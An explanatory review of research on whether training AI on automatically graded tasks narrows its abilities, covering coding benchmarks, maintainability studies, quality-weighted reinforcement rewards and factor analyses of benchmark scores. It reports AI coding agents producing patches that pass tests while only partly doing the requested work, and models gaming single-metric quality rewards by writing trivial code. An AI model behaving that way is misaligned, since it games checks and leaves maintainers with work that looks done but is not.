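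One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had listed this as a problem that should prevent the code from being merged.

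Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks. These scores don't isolate code quality, because a patch that doesn't work also scores zero. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3. On the previous version they were seven points apart, at 54.6 and 47.5. Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

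Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. So some qualities that tests usually miss have improved, although a comparison of finished models can't show whether training on tests helped. The gap in security is still large. On about four in ten tasks in one benchmark, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure.

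Researchers can also test maintainability directly by having someone change the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from a project and had a model rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the tests the original code had passed. The same model then tried to resolve a benchmark issue, starting either from its own version or from the human original.

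| Model | SWE-bench Verified, human code (%) | SWE-bench Verified, own code (%) | SWE-bench Pro, human code (%) | SWE-bench Pro, own code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| GLM 4.7 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.7 | 68.7 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

In 454 cases across four benchmarks, a model succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In 64 per cent of these, it succeeded from the human code. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better.

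This is good evidence that two programs can pass the same tests but differ in how easy they are to build on. Contamination could also explain part of the difference. The models had probably seen the human code and the fix that followed it, which would make the human version easier for them to work with. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) also judges agents' code by how well later agents do with it, and concludes that tests on human-written code overstate what agents can sustain on their own.

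Problems also appear after maintainers have merged the code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10 per cent of human contributions needed a fix, for example, about 15 per cent of the agents' would. The agents may have had different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of their code. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote about 70 per cent of the fixes to it.

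SWE-CoWork is a harder test, in which agents work in a simulated company where 26 colleagues each hold some of the requirements for an assignment. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63 per cent of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed under 8 per cent of their assignments. Much of this difference could arise because completing an assignment requires passing all its tests. If an assignment had six independent tests and an agent passed each with probability 0.63, the agent would pass all six only about 6 per cent of the time.

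### Rewarding quality as well as tests

Training experiments can show the effect of a reward, which finished models can't. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns, 2025) added automated measures of code quality to the reward and compared the result with a control run without them. The code scored better on these measures than the control's and was at least as likely to be correct.

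*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The researchers trained two copies of a 310-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. One copy got the usual reward for passing all tests. For the other, a separate model compared the passing patches for each task and ranked them on five criteria, including whether they addressed the root cause and changed only what was necessary.

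The ranking shifts credit among the patches that pass. Suppose three of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.375, and in the version of GRPO used here, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each passing patch gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the grader gives the three patches quality factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4, which average 0.75, their new advantages are

0.625 × 1 ÷ 0.75 = 0.83

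0.625 × 0.85 ÷ 0.75 = 0.71

0.625 × 0.4 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33

The total is still 1.875, and the failed attempts still have an advantage of −0.375. A patch's quality counts only if the patch passes the tests. This requirement matters because Kadam's review of 628 studies found that models learn to game a reward based on a single automated measure of quality, sometimes by writing trivial code.

After 28 steps, the copy with the quality ranking passed 62.2 per cent of tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2 per cent for the copy rewarded only for passing tests. A separate judge, Claude Opus 5, gave the first copy's work an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5 and the second's 3.70. Among patches that passed, those from the first copy had an average win rate of 69.8 per cent. So rewarding quality did not reduce the number of tests passed, and it may have made training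 more stable.

The quality result is less impressive than it looks. The judge used the same five criteria as the reward, so it measured what training had targeted and wasn't an independent check. The comparison covered only 30 tasks and was made while the tests-only copy was deteriorating, having fallen from 58.5 per cent eight steps earlier. Because it compares two trained copies, it doesn't show whether rewarding tests alone made the code worse than before training or only failed to improve it. Maintainers could settle that by reviewing patches from both copies and the untrained model without knowing which was which.

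## Whether benchmark scores still predict one another

Maintainers' reviews compare one benchmark with a fuller judgement of the same work. Comparing scores across all public benchmarks allows a broader check. If training with verifiers improves checkable skills much more than other skills, scores on checkable and uncheckable tasks may become less correlated across models, and a model's mathematics score would be a poorer predictor of how well it writes or gives advice.

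Narrowing changes the correlation between benchmarks only if training affects models unevenly. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a test that can be graded automatically, and the same on one that can't. Further training then raises every score by 30 points on the first test and 6 on the second, to 70, 80 and 90 on the first and 46, 56 and 66 on the second. The correlation is still 1, although scores rose five times as much on the first test. But if the models had instead gained 50, 30 and 10 points on the first test, they would score 90, 80 and 70 on it, and the correlation would be −1. A falling correlation would therefore be evidence of narrowing, but a steady one doesn't rule it out.

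### Freiesleben's four steps

A developer needs a nomological network, the theory of how abilities relate, to know which correlations to expect. In the first of Freiesleben's four steps, the developer defines this network and decides how much weight each narrow task gets. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

Next, the developer writes a benchmark for each narrow task. The items have to represent the task fairly and be new to the models, and the scores should agree with those from an independently built benchmark of the same task. If someone plans to rely on the scores, for example to choose a model for filling in tax forms, there also needs to be evidence that models with higher scores do that work better in practice.

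The third step is to calculate a weighted average of the task scores for every model on a leaderboard and compare the correlations with the network's predictions. If they disagree, the last step is to revise either the benchmarks or the network, though the data alone can't show which is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature and changing the network redefines the ability.

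Borsboom objects to this approach because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben grants that correlations don't establish a cause. But if a real ability inside a model causes its scores, systematic correlations should follow, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for this explanation. If there is no such ability, agreement still partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

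The reply is reasonable, but on current leaderboards the condition's requirement for convergent evidence is very easy to meet, while discriminant evidence is hard to find, because nearly all benchmarks correlate with one another. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain such correlations. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest version assumes one general factor:

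score = loading × general factor + a part specific to the benchmark

If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose that mathematics correlates 0.72 with coding and 0.63 with science, and that coding correlates 0.56 with science. Then

mathematics loading = √(0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56) = 0.9

The coding loading is 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, and the science loading is 0.63 ÷ 0.9 = 0.7. The factor explains 81, 64 and 49 per cent of the variation in the three benchmarks (the squares of their loadings), or about 65 per cent on average. If two coding benchmarks in a larger table had a correlation higher than the product of their loadings, the excess would suggest a second factor.

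*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 per cent of the variation in scores on ten current benchmarks. The mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 has a loading of 0.870 on this factor and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench has a loading of 0.926, which implies a correlation of about 0.81 between them.

A factor's size is its eigenvalue, measured in units of one benchmark's variation, so an eigenvalue of 7.5 in a table of ten benchmarks means the factor accounts for 75 per cent of the total variation. Chance alone produces some factors, so researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than random tables of the same shape usually give. Many studies use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation,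 but doesn't separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

### Size, release date and the general factor

A general factor could simply reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied this using Open LLM Leaderboard results on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short-answer problems. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), ordinary factor analysis of those results gave one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation and correlated with the number of parameters. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

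Kearns faults both of the usual ways to estimate abilities from benchmarks. Latent factor models, which psychologists developed for people, explain scores by hidden abilities plus measurement error but leave out model size. Scaling laws predict performance from size. A newer variant, the observational scaling law, reduces many scores to a few numbers that it uses to predict other scores, but it leaves out measurement error. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences a model's abilities, which determine its scores along with measurement error. This model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling law.

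Benchmarks agree partly because large models do better than small ones at nearly everything. A larger model may really reason better, so this doesn't make the agreement spurious. The remaining correlation of 0.48 shows that models of similar size also tend to be good or bad at several tasks together.

For leading models, Zhu used release date instead of size, which developers mostly keep secret. The data came from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Of 421 model configurations (one model can appear at several reasoning settings), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in July 2026. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 points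 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error on this change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

Later models have newer data and better training, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with any effect of the date itself. Comparing only models released within the same few months partly avoids this problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

### What remains after the general factor

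The Epoch AI Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model at any point on the scale, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. If training on automatically graded tasks causes narrowing, models with a lot of that training should score above the curves on such tasks and below them on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the single scale predicted scores very well for the 39 benchmarks then in the index.

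In the same analysis, the first principal component captured about half of the variation in the data and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weights to vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were Claude Opus 4 and four versions of Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 scored lowest.

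Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a large general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

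Training experiments are better suited to this question because they can train a model on one subject and not the others. In single-subject experiments, training on mathematics did improve scores in other subjects, though usually by much less than in mathematics.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found a second dimension in a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3 per cent of the cells had a score, so they used the known scores to estimate the rest. Two numbers per model were enough to predict most results well. The first was general capability, on which all 133 benchmarks, including those based on human preferences, had the same sign. The second separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web search.

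They cite research by Zhang and colleagues that links this second dimension to how much a model trained on the type of task a benchmark uses. This is what one would expect if models trained unevenly on tasks that a program can grade, but both ends of the dimension consist mostly of such tasks. The mathematics end also includes AIME 2026 and another contest from February 2026, whereas several of the coding benchmarks at the other end are years older, so part of the split may come from which generation of models took which tests.

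The method also predicted a model's other public scores from its results on five inexpensive benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2026, with a median error of 4.55 points. The data mix developers' own figures with outside tests run under different conditions, but competition mathematics scores evidently still carry a good deal of information about other published scores.

### Before and after reasoning models

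*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the most direct comparison over time. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and, within separate periods, analysed four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last period begins with OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share (%) |
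|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64 |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent might reflect narrowing, but four models are far too few to establish it. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component explained 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

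The decline also began too early for reasoning models to have caused all of it, since the share had already dropped to 80 per cent by September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising, for example by training models further on code. Another possible cause is that the best models were approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks. When scores bunch near the top, small errors can hide a correlation.

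Krakauer also sees signs that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the method itself produces most of this pattern. When Krakauer subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a high one forces the others lower. If the five remainders were equally variable, their average correlation would be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, even without any real trade-off.

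Zeng and Papailiopoulos offer better evidence that the relations between benchmark scores have been stable. They predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using only five of each model's own scores and the scores of models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points, close to the 4.6 they got when they hid scores at random. If new training methods had greatly changed these relations, predictions based on older models should have been much worse. However, at least 51 of the 84 models in the table were reasoning models, so this mostly tests stability since reasoning models arrived, not between the periods before and after their arrival.

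All four of Krakauer's benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Even a well-established decline in how well their scores predict one another would therefore show only that checkable skills have become less correlated with each other, not whether they have become less correlated with uncheckable skills. Nobody seems to have compared checkable and uncheckable tasks across enough models from before and after the shift to training on automatically graded tasks.

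### A table made mostly of graded answers

One reason is that few benchmarks measure work that can't be graded automatically. Exact matching is by far the most common scoring method in the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Only 1.8 per cent relied solely on human ratings, and 3.1 per cent solely on a language model as judge. Multiple-choice questions appeared in 40.0 per cent and answers of a few words in 38.5 per cent. Longer free responses appeared in 46.4 per cent, but only 17.8 per cent used them alone.

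The way tasks are chosen also makes benchmarks more likely to agree. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2 per cent drew on human exams and other existing sources. In 12.3 per cent, all the tasks came from whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0 per cent, some of them did. Scores on two benchmarks that borrow from the same exam can correlate just because the benchmarks share questions or a format.

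A table like this can produce a dominant general factor even if uncheckable work is entirely unrelated to it. Suppose nine checkable benchmarks all correlate 0.8 with each other, and a tenth measure, of uncheckable work, correlates with none of them. The general factor's eigenvalue is

1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4

The factor therefore explains 74 per cent of the variation, about the same as in the studies of real benchmarks. The tenth measure has an eigenvalue of 1, too small for the usual rules to count it as a second factor. Readers could spot the problem from its loading of zero, but only if the table included that measure. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the general point that the number of significant factors is only a lower limit on the number of separate abilities, because benchmarks can't reveal abilities they don't test.

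GDPval is a useful exception in Zhu's table. It covers paid professional work and reports an Elo rating, which comes from comparing models' work in pairs rather than matching stored answers. It is one of four "economic" benchmarks that correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. These four didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Academic scores are therefore still informative about at least this kind of work.

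A single score still misses some of the differences between models. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77 per cent of the differences between models and the three factors explained 81 per cent. This improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, although the average predicted better under another family of statistical models. Zhu attributes the apparent conflict with the test that found only one factor to the two tests' different thresholds. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to count and had only 0.91, whereas a modest gain in prediction was enough to pass the prediction test.

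The extra factors also improved predictions of the academic benchmarks, so they aren't specific to professional work. Each prediction of an economic benchmark could also draw on the other three. Leaving out all four together would more strictly test whether academic scores alone predict professional work, but Zhu did not do this.

### Anthropic, Ord and Patel on tasks without a verifier

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI could soon automate much of its own development. It says that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". If so, AI's performance on work that can't be graded automatically has kept pace with its performance on work that can.

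Anthropic's figures show fast progress. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at the company rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Many employees thought that its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay. Anthropic also asked models what to do next at 129 points where a researcher had made an unproductive choice. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

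Claude models judged both the coding sessions and the suggestions, and these graders may share the tested models' preferences. Changes in the work that employees gave Claude could also have affected its success rate. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue, perhaps the hardest part of research to grade.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the claim about a shared curve and expects unverifiable tasks to follow a lower one. An earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives one reason to take his view seriously. A model learning to predict text gets a training signal at every token. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds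 a quarter of the time, the result carries about 0.81 bits, or 0.00008 bits per token for a 10,000-token response.

Learning that slowly requires an enormous amount of practice. A developer can provide it in mathematics, where a program grades each attempt at almost no cost, but not in fields where experts must read every response. Reward models, rubrics and automatic proof graders make grading cheaper, so a field can still progress without an exact verifier. How much lower Ord's curve should be in such a field depends on how good those graders are.

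It is also hard to tell whether two skills are on the same curve. Anthropic reports that models made a piece of training code three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. There is no common scale for judging whether that is more or less progress than going from 51 to 64 per cent on research decisions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability in general has this problem, since a small step in a score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse. Combining scores in the Capabilities Index doesn't help, because the size of its intervals depends on modelling assumptions. A clearer claim would name two tasks and a level on each, such as the score at which an expert would accept the work without changes, and compare when models reach those levels.

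The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel divides tasks differently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that if a human-like learner were really close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". His June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must be both verifiable and "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point.

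Patel's example is computer use. A program can easily check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop, yet models had improved at this much more slowly than at coding. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but a real shop would detect and block a thousand agents testing its checkout. Developers can build replicas of popular websites instead, but this is expensive. No such replica exists for winning an election or building a company, and a single attempt may take years to produce a result. Patel also gives other reasons for the slow progress in computer use, including a shortage of good visual training data.

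If Patel is right, narrowing could also occur among checkable skills, with coding and mathematics moving ahead of tasks that are easy to grade but hard to practise repeatedly. The Claudiness dimension partly fits this prediction, since computer use and advanced mathematics are at its opposite ends. But the models that did relatively well at computer use were Anthropic's, so a company's priorities can apparently outweigh the difficulty of practising.

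The June essay called it an open empirical question whether training in enough artificial environments would produce a general problem-solver. By November, Patel had become much more optimistic about the pace of progress, and a major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

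Those advances in mathematics rule out some low estimates of what current methods can achieve. They are weaker evidence about fields where practice is slow, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects in which to check work and try again. In AI research, a program can time a piece of training code thousands of times a day, but finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing can take months.
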